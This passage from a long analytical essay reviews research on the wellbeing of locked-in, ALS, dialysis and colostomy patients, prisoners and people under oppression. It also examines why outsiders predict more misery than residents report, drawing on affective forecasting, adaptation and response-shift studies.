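The size of the gap between outsiders and patients depends on which questions one compares. The 56 per cent of outsiders who would decline to be kept alive is eight times the 7 per cent of French patients who wished for euthanasia. But declining to be kept alive is closer to declining resuscitation, which 58 per cent of the patients did. By that measure, the two groups hardly differ. That comparison isn't exact either, since a ventilator or feeding tube keeps someone alive every day and resuscitation is for an emergency.

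The conference audience also gave different answers to the first two of the three judgments described at the start, a preference about one's own life and a view of someone else's. Three quarters opposed withdrawing treatment from locked-in patients. A good many of them must therefore have thought that doctors should keep treating others in a condition in which they would not want to be kept alive themselves.

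Their view of the patients' lives was still bleak. When Demertzi and colleagues asked them to compare chronic locked-in syndrome with a vegetative or minimally conscious state, 59 per cent agreed that being locked in was worse for the patient. Those who agreed presumably believe that awareness makes the condition worse, whereas the happy majority of patients in Bruno's study had found something to be glad of in being aware.

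### Six years later

A single survey can't show whether contentment lasts. For *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) sent French patients the same questionnaire in 2007 and 2013, using the same scale as Bruno and colleagues. Of the thirty people who gave a score both times, eleven had improved, ten were unchanged and nine had got worse.

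Rousseau and colleagues take their results to suggest that life with locked-in syndrome is worth living. That goes a little beyond what they measured, because the scale doesn't show where life stops being worth living. The results do show that good reports can last. The 11 patients whose physical condition had worsened by 2013, for instance because they now needed a feeding tube or had developed chronic pain, did not score significantly lower than the others. With so few patients in that group, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

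People who relied on a yes-no code to communicate scored lower than people who didn't. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for suicidal thoughts, but it makes sense that life would be worse if you could only answer other people's questions and couldn't start a conversation.

Rousseau's study does not independently confirm Bruno's, because both teams recruited through the same French association only months apart and their samples probably overlap. Even so, 67 per cent of Rousseau's patients wanted resuscitation in 2007, against roughly 40 per cent of Bruno's. The researchers may have worded the question differently, or different members may have answered. Preferences also changed over time within Rousseau's sample. Of 23 people who wanted resuscitation in 2007, only 15 still wanted it in 2013.

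### Locked in by a progressive disease

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. People with ALS who become locked in have usually expected it for years, and most of them depend on a ventilator. For *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019) visited 19 such patients at home in Poland. Each interview took three to four hours, and most patients answered by blinking or picking out letters on a screen with their eyes.

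The results were more mixed than in France. On the same scale from −5 to +5, the median score was +1, with eleven patients above zero and eight below. Twenty-six per cent had clinically relevant depression, and another 47 per cent had milder symptoms. Yet only two patients had a clinically relevant wish to hasten their deaths, and the five who could no longer move at all reported a positive quality of life and no clinical depression.

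The patients' views of their treatment are the strongest part of the study. Seventeen of the 19 breathed through a tube in the windpipe, and all 17 said they would choose it again. Twelve of them had received the tube in an emergency, and Polish law did not allow them to have the ventilator switched off. So the group was not limited to people who had decided in advance that such a life was worth having, or who had stayed on the ventilator when they were free to stop. Still, people may speak well of a treatment they can't refuse.

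The researchers also asked caregivers, most of whom were partners or close relatives, to guess the patients' answers. According to the paper's summary, caregivers "significantly underestimated patient's well-being", but the detailed results support only part of that. Caregivers significantly overestimated how depressed the patients were (*p* = 0.004), but the difference in their ratings of quality of life could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.20).

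Aust, Linse and colleagues (2022), in *Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state*, found an even smaller gap among 15 German patients with ALS and their partners. As a group, the partners' estimates did not reliably differ from the patients' own ratings. On the simplest question, which asked for a rating from 0 to 10, six partners guessed too low and five too high. The patients whose partners guessed too high had a median rating of 3, so some partners were missing real unhappiness. Part of that pattern is expected, because a low score leaves more room for overestimation than a high one. Still, outsiders can err in both directions, and living with someone may remove much of the bias that strangers have.

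The same 15 patients rated their lives very differently depending on the question. Their median rating of their overall quality of life was 4 out of 10. When they instead picked the five areas of life that mattered most to them and rated their satisfaction with each, the median result was 66 out of 100. Most of those who chose family or marriage were very satisfied with it. A writer could therefore argue that locked-in patients live well by quoting only the second figure, or argue the opposite by quoting only the first.

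Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies and concluded that patients' psychological wellbeing was generally reasonable or similar to that of other people. Studies of patients who had been ill for more than five years tended to find good wellbeing, while two studies of patients ill for less than three years found more depression or anxiety. The review also reports that 27 to 68 per cent of patients had thoughts of suicide or euthanasia, but the upper figure looks like a mistake, because the review's own table gives 68 per cent as the share of Bruno's patients who had *never* had suicidal thoughts. The same table shows that 53 per cent of them had contemplated euthanasia at some point, while 7 per cent wanted it at the time of the survey.

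### People whose health the public values below zero

The locked-in studies don't use the health economists' scale, so they don't directly test the values that the public gives to severe states. A small Swedish study comes closer. Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues (2019), in *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation*, used a national register to find everyone who had received inpatient rehabilitation for the syndrome between 2007 and 2014. They found ten people, of whom three had died and four took part. Three of the four had negative EQ-5D scores, and three reported a good quality of life. At least two people therefore reported a good quality of life while having a score that rates their health as worse than death.

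Bernfort and colleagues looked for the same conflict on a larger scale. They sent a questionnaire to 10,000 people aged 65 and over in two Swedish municipalities and got 6,611 usable replies. According to the original UK value set, 115 of these people (1.8 per cent) were in states worse than death. Their average age was 81, and two thirds were women.

About 45 per cent of the 115 respondents said they were happy or fairly happy, and about 55 per cent said they were not so happy. On another question, 46 per cent called their lives at least quite satisfactory. Fewer than 15 per cent were very dissatisfied with life.

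Bernfort and colleagues found that these people were worse off than respondents with positive scores on every question about happiness and satisfaction, so the value set seems to put people in roughly the right order. They object that it sets the line for "worse than dead" too high, above many people who are fairly content.

The paper's title asks whether people in these states would rather be dead, but the questionnaire didn't include that question. We can reasonably infer that a happy person wouldn't. An unhappy person might or might not, and more than half of the 115 were unhappy. The study therefore gives good reason to think that the value set is wrong about a large minority of these people, but it doesn't show how many of the rest would rather be dead.

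### Poverty, prison and dictatorship

A paralysed person in France or Sweden may have a devoted family, publicly funded carers and legal protection. People under a permanent tyranny would have lost their freedom to other people, who might go on harming them. Evidence about poverty, imprisonment and oppression is therefore closer than evidence about paralysis to the futures that Farquhar and the other writers on totalitarianism had in mind.

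In *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), the psychologists Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener reported interviews with 83 people in Calcutta, including slum residents, sex workers and people who slept on the pavement. On average, they rated their lives as a whole slightly negatively but particular parts of their lives positively. The researchers concluded that the interviewees were less satisfied than better-off groups but more satisfied than one might expect, perhaps because of their close relationships. The German patients with ALS also rated the parts of their lives higher than the whole.

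The British pilot survey found that people can imagine being dissatisfied with life and still wanting to go on living, so the Calcutta sample's slightly negative average satisfaction rating doesn't show that these lives fell below the neutral point. But the Calcutta result is weaker than the French one, in which most of Bruno's patients said they were happy.

In *Suicide in prisons* (2017), Seena Fazel, Taanvi Ramesh and Keith Hawton compared 24 high-income countries and found that male prisoners typically killed themselves at more than three times the rate of men of similar age outside prison, and female prisoners at more than nine times the rate of other women. Prison is probably only part of the reason, because many prisoners had mental illnesses or addictions before they arrived.

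Suicide rates are also a poor way to count lives that are worse than death. Several European prison systems had more than 100 suicides a year for every 100,000 prisoners. That is a very high suicide rate, but it is still only about one prisoner in a thousand. Survival doesn't show that the others were glad to be alive, because guards take away the means of suicide, and prisoners may have religious objections, children outside or a release date to wait for.

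The evidence on solitary confinement is bleaker. Fatos Kaba and colleagues (2014), in *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates*, examined nearly 245,000 admissions to New York City's jails. Only 7.3 per cent of admissions included time in solitary, but these accounted for 53.3 per cent of all recorded acts of self-harm. Some people may have hurt themselves to get out of solitary, which would make self-harm a less direct measure of despair but would still suggest that they found their conditions hard to bear. By contrast, a study of Colorado prisons by Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues found that most men in long-term segregation did not deteriorate psychologically over a year. Critics objected that men in the comparison groups had also spent time in isolation.

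The evidence about slavery consists mostly of testimony. In the 1930s, interviewers for the US government's Federal Writers' Project recorded the memories of more than 2,300 people who had been enslaved. Some described their years in slavery with some fondness. But most of the people interviewed had been children at the time, they were speaking about seventy years after emancipation, during the Depression, and many were talking to white interviewers in the segregated South. We can't infer from their accounts what enslaved adults would have said in private in 1850.

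Frederick Douglass published his *Narrative* in 1845, seven years after he escaped slavery. He recalled regretting that he existed and wishing himself dead, and he had no doubt that he would have killed himself, or done something to get himself killed, if he had not hoped to be free. He found life barely bearable, and only because his enslavement might end. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would take that hope away. People might therefore find life worth continuing under a temporary tyranny but not under a permanent one, even if daily conditions were the same.

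Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, observed in *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986) that suicide was rare in the camps. One of his explanations was that prisoners struggling to get through each day had no time to think about killing themselves. He did not think the rarity of suicide meant that they found their lives worth living. If he was right, using suicide counts to judge how bad life is in the worst conditions would badly mislead us.

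North Korea is the closest existing case to the feared "world in chains", although there is still a world outside it. Independent researchers can't freely survey people there, so they interview those who have left. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland's *Witness to Transformation* (2011) draws on surveys of more than 1,300 refugees in China and 300 in South Korea. The questions dealt mainly with hunger, markets, punishment and political opinions. Haggard and Noland found a lot of psychological distress among the refugees in China, but those refugees were also in hiding and afraid of being sent back, so their distress can't be attributed to life in North Korea alone.

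There is little direct measurement of whether people living under oppression think their lives are worth continuing. Testimony about slavery, camps and dictatorship is plentiful, and much of it is terrible, but none of it comes from a representative group of adults who were asked this question while still oppressed and free to speak. The existing evidence does not show the happy majority that Bruno and colleagues found among members of a French patients' association, and it would be a mistake to assume that slaves or political prisoners would have given similar answers.

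### The people missing from the samples

Even for locked-in syndrome, the patients who answered are a minority of those the researchers tried to reach.

| Study | Approached or identified | In the result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno and colleagues | 168 | 65 | 39% |
| Rousseau and colleagues, both years | 197 | 30 | 15% |
| Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues | 103 | 19 | 18% |
| Aust and colleagues | 52 | 15 | 29% |
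| Svernling and colleagues | 10 | 4 | 40% |

In Bruno's study, 77 of the 168 patients never replied. The researchers left out another 26 who had skipped questions about their quality of life and who had less education and more pain than the 65 who remained. Of those 65, 72 per cent were happy. The share among all 168 would be 28 per cent if everyone missing was unhappy and 89 per cent if everyone missing was happy. Neither extreme is likely, but the claim that most locked-in patients are happy would be false for the 168 if fewer than 38 of the 103 missing people were happy.

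Bruno and colleagues think most of the biases in their study made locked-in people look happier than they are. All of their patients belonged to an association, which suggests they were medically stable and had some social contact. They also needed someone to help them answer, and a patient may find it hard to tell his wife, letter by letter, that his life is miserable. As the neuroscientist Niels Birbaumer pointed out in Undark's *Locked-in Syndrome and the Misplaced Presumption of Misery*, members of such associations tend to get good care, which many patients in poorer countries can't afford.

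Surveys of locked-in patients also can't include those who died before they could be asked. Rousseau and colleagues cite an older estimate that 87 per cent of people who become locked in through a stroke or similar event die within four months. Some of these deaths follow from other people's judgments. The neurologist Steven Laureys, one of Bruno's co-authors, told Undark that many of the deaths he sees in intensive care happen because doctors choose not to intervene. Patients who had been locked in for longer were happier. They may have grown happier with time, or the unhappy ones may have died sooner, perhaps because they were more prone to complications or because doctors treated them less vigorously.

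Most people with ALS never reach the locked-in state, because they die when their breathing fails. *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS* gives the share who receive long-term ventilation through the windpipe as 0 per cent in the UK, 6 per cent in the United States, about 22 per cent in Denmark and around 30 per cent in Japan. The rest may not all have judged life on a ventilator to be worse than death, but if they did, the studies include only the small group who disagreed.

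Some people refuse this kind of ventilation, but others never get the choice. For *'An Unimaginable Challenge'* (2025), Ozeki-Hayashi and Wilkinson interviewed 16 doctors in Japan, the UK and the United States. Most of the British doctors said they would not mention it unless the patient did, because the health service would not provide it. In the United States, most insurers don't pay for it. In Japan public insurance does, but doctors fear prosecution if they later switch the ventilator off, so some patients may remain on one against their will. The number of people on ventilators therefore reflects money and law as much as what patients think of living on one.

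Some patients can't tell us how they find their lives. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* (Graham, 2021) notes that brain scans suggest roughly 15 per cent of patients diagnosed as vegetative are in fact aware. Researchers have communicated with a few of them by asking them to imagine, for example, playing tennis for "yes", and watching for the matching brain activity. One man whom doctors had believed to be vegetative for twelve years answered in this way that he was not in pain. Graham argues that we shouldn't presume these patients' lives are not worth living, since healthy people so often misjudge severe disability. But favourable reports from people who can communicate are weak evidence about people who can't, especially as being able to communicate seems to help make a locked-in life go well.

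Even patients who can communicate do not always report their suffering. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49 per cent of 51 patients said they were in pain, and most of them had not told clinical staff.

Selection could bias refugees' accounts in either direction. People who risk their lives to leave a country are probably unhappier there than the average person who stays, so their accounts may make ordinary life sound worse than it is for most. But prisoners in the harshest camps have the least chance of getting out, and those who die there leave no account, so the accounts we have may understate the worst conditions. Levi similarly said that he and his fellow survivors were not the true witnesses, because they were an exceptional minority who had been lucky or privileged enough never to reach the bottom.

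## Why outsiders predict more misery than residents report

The people missing from these surveys may account for part of the gap between outsiders and residents. Psychologists have mostly tried to explain the rest by studying the outsiders' predictions. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of research on how people predict feelings, we usually know whether an event will feel good or bad, but we overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

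The cause of the error affects whether we should expect it in other cases. Someone who overestimates the misery of paralysis because she forgets that paralysed people still enjoy meals and gossip won't necessarily misjudge a life without either.

### Focusing on what is different

In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their satisfaction with their lives from −5 to +5. Others guessed how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

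The students in the two regions were equally satisfied, with averages only 0.01 apart. But Midwesterners expected a student in California to be 0.57 points more satisfied than one in the Midwest, and Californians expected a difference of 0.64. Both groups were right that Californians liked their weather better, by about four points in winter, but wrong to think this would make much difference to how people felt about their lives as a whole. When Schkade and Kahneman adjusted for predicted satisfaction with winter weather, California's predicted advantage disappeared.

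They called this a focusing illusion, in which people give too much weight to the part of a life that has their attention. Someone imagining paraplegia thinks about the disability, while someone who has had it for years is often thinking about other things. In a smaller survey of 119 students, those who had never known a paraplegic guessed that paraplegics spend 43 per cent of their time in a bad mood and 32 per cent in a good one. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20 and 53 per cent. The survey didn't include paraplegics, so it can't show which group's guesses were more accurate.

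Schkade and Kahneman began this research to find out how well people can predict the effect of a changed climate on future generations. They suspected that people would exaggerate the harm to wellbeing by underestimating how well their descendants could adapt. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the American electricity industry supports, paid for the work.

They also acknowledged that focusing on something is less of a mistake when it really is important. A starving person thinks about food for much of the day, so an outsider who pictures that life as mostly hunger may be roughly right.

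### Coping that people don't foresee

After a setback, people make excuses, blame someone else or decide that they never wanted the thing anyway, mostly without noticing. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) called these habits a "psychological immune system". They argued that people who don't know they have one overestimate how long they will feel bad.

In one of their six studies, 91 women at the University of Texas applied for a small job that paid $25 for testing products and advertisements. Each woman read her answers to 15 questions into a microphone. Half believed that one business student would decide based on questions that had little to do with the job. The others believed that three students would hear answers to relevant questions and would reject an applicant only if all three independently found her unfit. Some of the women predicted how happy they would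 be if they didn't get the job, and then everyone received a rejection letter.

The women who made predictions expected to be about two points less happy, on a ten-point scale, ten minutes after a rejection, whichever procedure they faced. After ten minutes, those rejected by the lone student were back to their starting level, while those rejected by the panel were 1.26 points below theirs. One badly informed judge is easier to dismiss than three well-informed ones, and the women had not foreseen that this would help them.

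The experiment suggests that recovery depends partly on whether people can explain a misfortune away, and some misfortunes are easier to explain away than others. But losing a $25 job is much less serious than losing the use of your legs, so the result may not apply to severe misfortunes.

Gilbert and colleagues list five other reasons why people overestimate how long they will feel bad. One is that people exaggerate the misery of failure to make themselves work harder to avoid it, and anyone campaigning against a terrible future has a similar motive. Another is that people picture the wrong event, which could lead to errors in either direction because the real event may be worse than the one they imagined.

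The same paper cites research suggesting that even being sent to a concentration camp affects long-term happiness less than one might expect. But such research follows survivors after their release. People under a permanent tyranny would have to adapt to living under it, which is very different from recovering after release.

### Moods on dialysis

Most comparisons of outsiders and residents rely on general questions about quality of life, which people answer from memory. Kahneman and Riis explain in *Living, and thinking about it* that memory is a poor guide to how an experience felt. We tend to judge an episode by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted.

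Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* by measuring moods as they happened. They recruited 49 people with kidney failure, who had to spend about three hours on a blood-cleaning machine three times a week and keep to a strict diet. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, and at each beep they rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Both groups also estimated how they would feel in other circumstances.

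| Average mood, −2 to +2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate of a typical week, beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The difference in measured mood between dialysis patients and healthy people could easily have been due to chance. But the healthy people expected that on dialysis they would feel bad more than good. If wellbeing is happiness, they wrongly placed life on dialysis below the neutral point.

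Riis and colleagues' figures are compatible with a real difference in mood between dialysis patients and healthy people of up to about 0.3 points. The healthy people rated their own typical mood at 0.67 and expected dialysis to lower it by just over one point. Even if the real difference was 0.3, they predicted one more than three times as large.

The patients made the opposite mistake, guessing that their mood would have been 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the actual mood of healthy people. Even after years on dialysis, they did not realize how far they had adapted. The Happier Lives Institute describes a similar result among people waiting for a kidney transplant, who expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 and later reported a gain of 15.

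So people seem to exaggerate the effects of big changes, good or bad. If they do the same when judging whole futures, they will overrate utopias as well as underrate tyrannies. In the earlier invented example of how priorities might shift, the value of 10 for the good future would then be too high.

Non-participants are also less likely to have skewed the results of the dialysis study than those of the locked-in surveys. Only 35 per cent of eligible patients agreed to take part, but the researchers asked 126 of those who declined a short question about their mood. Most answered, and their average was 0.74, close to the participants' 0.70. The study still leaves out patients who found dialysis unbearable and stopped, because people with kidney failure die without it.

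Psychologists disagree about how much of the general forecasting error is real. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that people asked how happy they would be after an event often describe how they would feel *about* the event. Researchers then compare these answers with people's overall mood, which makes the forecasts look exaggerated. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert replied that the bias is real despite this criticism. The criticism applies less to the dialysis study than to most, because the healthy participants estimated what percentage of the time they would spend in each mood.

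### Asking people to think again

If outsiders underrate life with a disability because they focus on the disability, reminding them of the rest of life should raise their ratings. Peter Ubel, one of the dialysis researchers, and his colleagues tested this in 2001 by asking members of the public to think about the many parts of life that a disability might or might not affect. The exercise did not raise participants' ratings of life with the disability. Riis and colleagues cite that study as one reason to doubt that the focusing illusion explains the gap between what outsiders predict and what patients report about illness, even if it explains beliefs about California.

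Ubel's group had more success when they asked people to think about adaptation. In *Disability and Sunshine* (2005), people predicted a better quality of life with paraplegia after considering how their feelings about bad events change over time.

Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, used the person trade-off, in which respondents judge how many people with a condition a programme would have to save to do as much good as one that saves a given number of healthy people. Of the 359 online respondents, some considered patients who already had paraplegia and others considered patients who would be newly paralysed. Half of each group first did an exercise about their own ability to adapt to bad events in general and to paraplegia.

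The exercise raised the value people placed on saving patients with existing paraplegia (*p* = 0.03) and those with new paraplegia (*p* = 0.05), though these *p*-values don't measure how large the increases were. People had valued the two groups very differently before the exercise, but afterwards their valuations were within 2 per cent of each other. This suggests that outsiders asked about *being* paralysed often imagine *becoming* paralysed, as Schkade and Kahneman had suspected.

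This comparison didn't measure how much of the gap between outsiders and residents remained, so the 2 per cent is not an estimate of it. An exercise that dwells on how well people adapt also strongly hints at which way the answers should go, so higher ratings are not necessarily more accurate.

People with new disabilities can overestimate how well they will adapt. Peeters, Smith and colleagues asked such patients how much they expected to improve, then followed them up. In both of their studies, the patients expected significant improvement in all three areas the researchers asked about but later reported little. Healthy people in the dialysis study, by contrast, underestimated adaptation.

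There may also be less error to correct than these experiments assume. *Making Everyone's Preferences Count*, a working paper on how to value health treatments, allows for adaptation by assuming that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. A healthy person would then see paralysis as a large loss, while someone paralysed for ten years would treat it as the reference point. The two could disagree about how bad paralysis is without either being wrong about daily life with it.

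### How far people recover

The most famous study of adaptation, by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), compared 22 lottery winners with 29 paralysed accident victims. The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability* repeats the common claim that both groups returned to their earlier level of happiness, but the researchers interviewed them only once. The accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.82 for a group of ordinary people. They were much happier than most outsiders would expect, but they had not fully recovered.

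According to the same article, most later studies of disability also measured happiness only after the disability began, so they can show improvement but not how much happiness people initially lost. Panel surveys, which collect answers from the same people every year, can show both.

Richard Lucas used two of these surveys for *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007). In the German one, he followed 679 people for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Across the two surveys, life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the group, and recovered little.

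Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee were more optimistic in *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008). Using British panel data and a different statistical model, they estimated that people regained about 30 per cent of their lost life satisfaction after a severe disability and about 50 per cent after a moderate one. Ivana Anusic, Stevie Yap and Lucas later analysed Swiss data and again found relatively long-lasting declines in life satisfaction after disability.

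These results are compatible with the dialysis study, whose researchers could easily have missed a drop as small as the smallest in Lucas's results. They calculated that they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in mood of 0.23 points, which is nearly half a standard deviation.

Outsiders can also be badly wrong even when people recover only partially. A standard deviation of life satisfaction is often around two points on a 0–10 scale, so even the largest drop Lucas found would take someone from 7 to about 4.5, still well above most estimates of the neutral point.

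Losing a job can also have a lasting effect on life satisfaction. Lucas, Andrew Clark, Yannis Georgellis and Ed Diener followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years for *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004). On average, people who became unemployed did not fully regain their earlier satisfaction, even after finding work again.

Unemployment may affect people's moods less than their satisfaction with life. Kahneman and Riis had suggested that it probably harms both. But in *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked Germans to go through the previous day episode by episode, and found that the unemployed felt about as good over the whole day as people with jobs. The unemployed felt worse during similar activities, but they didn't have to spend hours at work, which most people enjoy less than leisure. Whether people have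 "adapted" can therefore depend on which kind of wellbeing researchers measure.

### When adaptation works

*The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, a philosophical paper on wellbeing, argues that adaptation involves judgment and ways of coping as well as getting used to things, and that it depends on people's social and physical surroundings. A hardship can therefore become bearable in one setting and stay unbearable in another.

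Adjusting to a disability usually takes time. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues, who interviewed the locked-in patients in Poland, note that people whose ALS progresses quickly rarely report the same good results. When someone loses the use of a hand one month and their speech the next, their condition changes before they can adjust to it. The researchers also list strong social support as a precondition, and every patient in their study lived with a carer.

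People may adapt better to a hardship when it is permanent. For *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel into a bag outside the body. Patients whose colostomies were permanent ended up more satisfied with their lives than those whose colostomies could later be reversed, perhaps because the patients who expected a reversal put off adjusting.

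This result makes it harder to say what life under a permanent tyranny would be like. The hope of freedom sustained Frederick Douglass, while the colostomy patients did better without hope. But a colostomy changes little from month to month, whereas a slaveholder could sell a man's children at any time. Even a tyranny that lasted forever could leave its subjects with nothing stable to adapt to.

To adapt, people also need something else to think about. Dialysis patients can read, talk or watch television during treatment, and do most ordinary things between sessions. *Thinking about it*, an analysis of 1,173 American surveys, found that people's time trade-off answers were related to how often and how intensely they had negative thoughts about their health. The Happier Lives Institute argues that people adapt less to depression than to many physical disabilities because depression affects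 their thoughts so much of the time, and it makes a similar case about chronic pain.

The evidence on particular conditions is more mixed than that account suggests. According to the Office of Health Economics, one study found that people with diabetes, asthma or migraine rated their health better the longer they had been ill, while people with depression or cancer did not. But the Happier Lives Institute cites research in which migraine did lasting harm to psychological wellbeing. Both findings could be right, since people with migraine may stop thinking of themselves as unhealthy while still being miserable several days a month.

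Constant intrusion can prevent adaptation even when the hardship is fairly mild. *Hedonic Adaptation*, a review by Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), found little evidence that people get used to noise. In one study, people living near a new road were about as annoyed by the traffic after sixteen months as after four. Prisoners, by contrast, often adapted considerably after a difficult start. This is some evidence that people can adapt to losing their freedom, but it comes mostly from prisons with rules, routines and release dates.

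### Are outsiders always too gloomy?

Step 3 of the argument was that outsiders overestimate how miserable severely constrained lives are. The evidence for this is good for people with stable physical impairments who have treatment and support. The claim doesn't require these people to adapt fully, because outsiders can overestimate a loss that is real and permanent.

Outsiders don't always overestimate misery. The Happier Lives Institute cites an experiment in which people expected others to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia, although the reverse is closer to the truth. People with that expectation are likely to underestimate the misery depression causes.

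People sometimes predict their feelings accurately. In one study mentioned in the same review, Americans were extremely accurate about how strongly they would feel about the September 11 attacks up to seven years later. In other experiments it describes, people overestimated their feelings about events that were important and close, but tended to underestimate them when events seemed less important and more distant. Most people would see the fate of a civilisation thousands of years from now as distant, and many give it little thought.

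Step 3 therefore holds for lives like those of the dialysis patients, but not for every life that looks terrible from outside. Before giving less weight to an outsider's judgment of some other life, we would need reason to think that the people living it could adapt because their hardship would stay much the same, someone would help them, and they would have other things to think about and enjoy.

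## How far self-reports show that a life is worth living

Outsiders can be too gloomy about life with a condition, but that doesn't mean the people who have it judge it correctly. *Misimagining the unimaginable*, a 2005 article on the disability paradox by Ubel and others, concluded that patients misreport their wellbeing and that healthy people also mispredict it. A patient who reports a good life may have started using the rating scale differently. Or she may be describing her feelings accurately but lack things that matter whether or not she misses them.

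### Changing standards

Suppose a woman rates her chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain she can imagine. Then she has a kidney stone, which hurts far more than anything she had imagined, and afterwards she rates the same backache at 3, though it has not improved. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, use a case like this to explain response shift, a change in someone's standards, values or use of a rating scale that alters their answers about quality of life.

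The woman with the backache has recalibrated her scale. People can also change their priorities, as when someone with lasting injuries from a car crash comes to care more about relationships than about physical abilities. And they can come to interpret a question differently. After a depression, someone may count exhaustion as part of mental health.

Recalibration changes a person's score without changing their life, but a change of priorities may be a real improvement. If a paralysed climber stops caring about mountains and starts caring more about the friends she sees every day, her life may be going better by her own standards, and a higher score would be accurate. Whether to correct scores for changed priorities depends on what we think quality of life is, which we can't settle with a questionnaire.

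Patients do not seem to report good lives merely because they use the rating scale differently. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) describe a test of this in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*. People with and without diabetes or emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia, and then rated one of the two illnesses. If the patients had become more generous with the scale, they should have given higher scores to other misfortunes too. They didn't, and they ranked their own illness as less bad relative to the rest of the list than healthy people did.

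Patients might also claim to be happier than they are when researchers ask. To check this, Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues telephoned people with Parkinson's disease. They told half that the call came from the clinic that treated them, while the others thought it was a general survey by a local university. The two groups reported similar satisfaction with their lives.

These tests support the claim that patients feel better than outsiders expect, but they can't show where the neutral point is. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) found that most people treat the steps on a wellbeing scale as roughly equal, so that going from 2 to 3 is about as big a change as going from 7 to 8. But equal steps don't show where the neutral point is either. They also set aside whether one person's 6 means the same as another's.

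### Eighteen months for a cure

Colostomy patients seem to give conflicting answers about how bad their condition is. Smith, Ubel and colleagues asked them to imagine having ten years to live, and how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. According to Loewenstein and Ubel, the median answer was 18 months, although the patients' moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. On the usual time trade-off formula, life with a colostomy is then worth

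(120 − 18)/120 = 0.85

A measure based only on mood would show almost no loss from being on dialysis. In an older study, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys, which implies a value below 0.5 for life on dialysis.

Loewenstein and Ubel think people care about things that mood doesn't capture, such as having a meaningful life and being able to do what they want. They warn that a government that went by mood alone might not count a rise in paraplegia as a loss. In support, they describe an experiment in which healthy people thought about their ability to adapt, then said how much of their life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid paraplegia, a colostomy, an amputation below the knee or chronic pain. Thinking about adaptation had no significant effect on their answers, though similar exercises had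 raised people's estimates of how good life with a disability would be. So people may accept that they would be happy with a disability and still want very much to avoid it.

The patients' 18 months may partly result from overestimating, as the dialysis patients did, how much happier they would be without their condition. If so, the mood measure is closer to the truth than Loewenstein and Ubel allow.

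The answers of people who have lived both with and without a colostomy are also hard to interpret, even though these people might seem the best judges. *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* considers using such people to value illness. *Misremembering colostomies* (2006), by Smith, Ubel and colleagues, surveyed 195 people who had been given colostomies, 100 of whom had since had them reversed, and 567 members of the public. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as the public did. The researchers suspected that former patients were relying on a theory about how a colostomy must have affected them instead of remembering how it had.

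But the former patients may have remembered correctly. All of them had colostomies that surgeons could reverse, and in the six-month study by Smith and colleagues, patients who expected a reversal did not adapt. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average life satisfaction fell from 4.44 a week after leaving hospital to 3.95, while that of patients with permanent colostomies rose from 4.06 to 4.52. These figures are rough, because only 33 patients gave scores at both the beginning and the end. If the pattern is real, though, the former patients had lived through a worse version of the condition than the current patients whose colostomies were permanent.

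None of these answers puts life with a colostomy near the neutral point. Someone who thought such a life no better than death would be willing to give up all ten years for a cure, not just 18 months.

### Satisfaction, wanting to live and a good life

The six-month study also shows why satisfaction is a poor measure of how good a life is for the person living it. Hardly anyone would choose a permanent colostomy over a temporary one to be more satisfied six months later. Being satisfied with your life, wanting to go on living, and having a life that is good for you usually go together, but any of them can occur without the other two.

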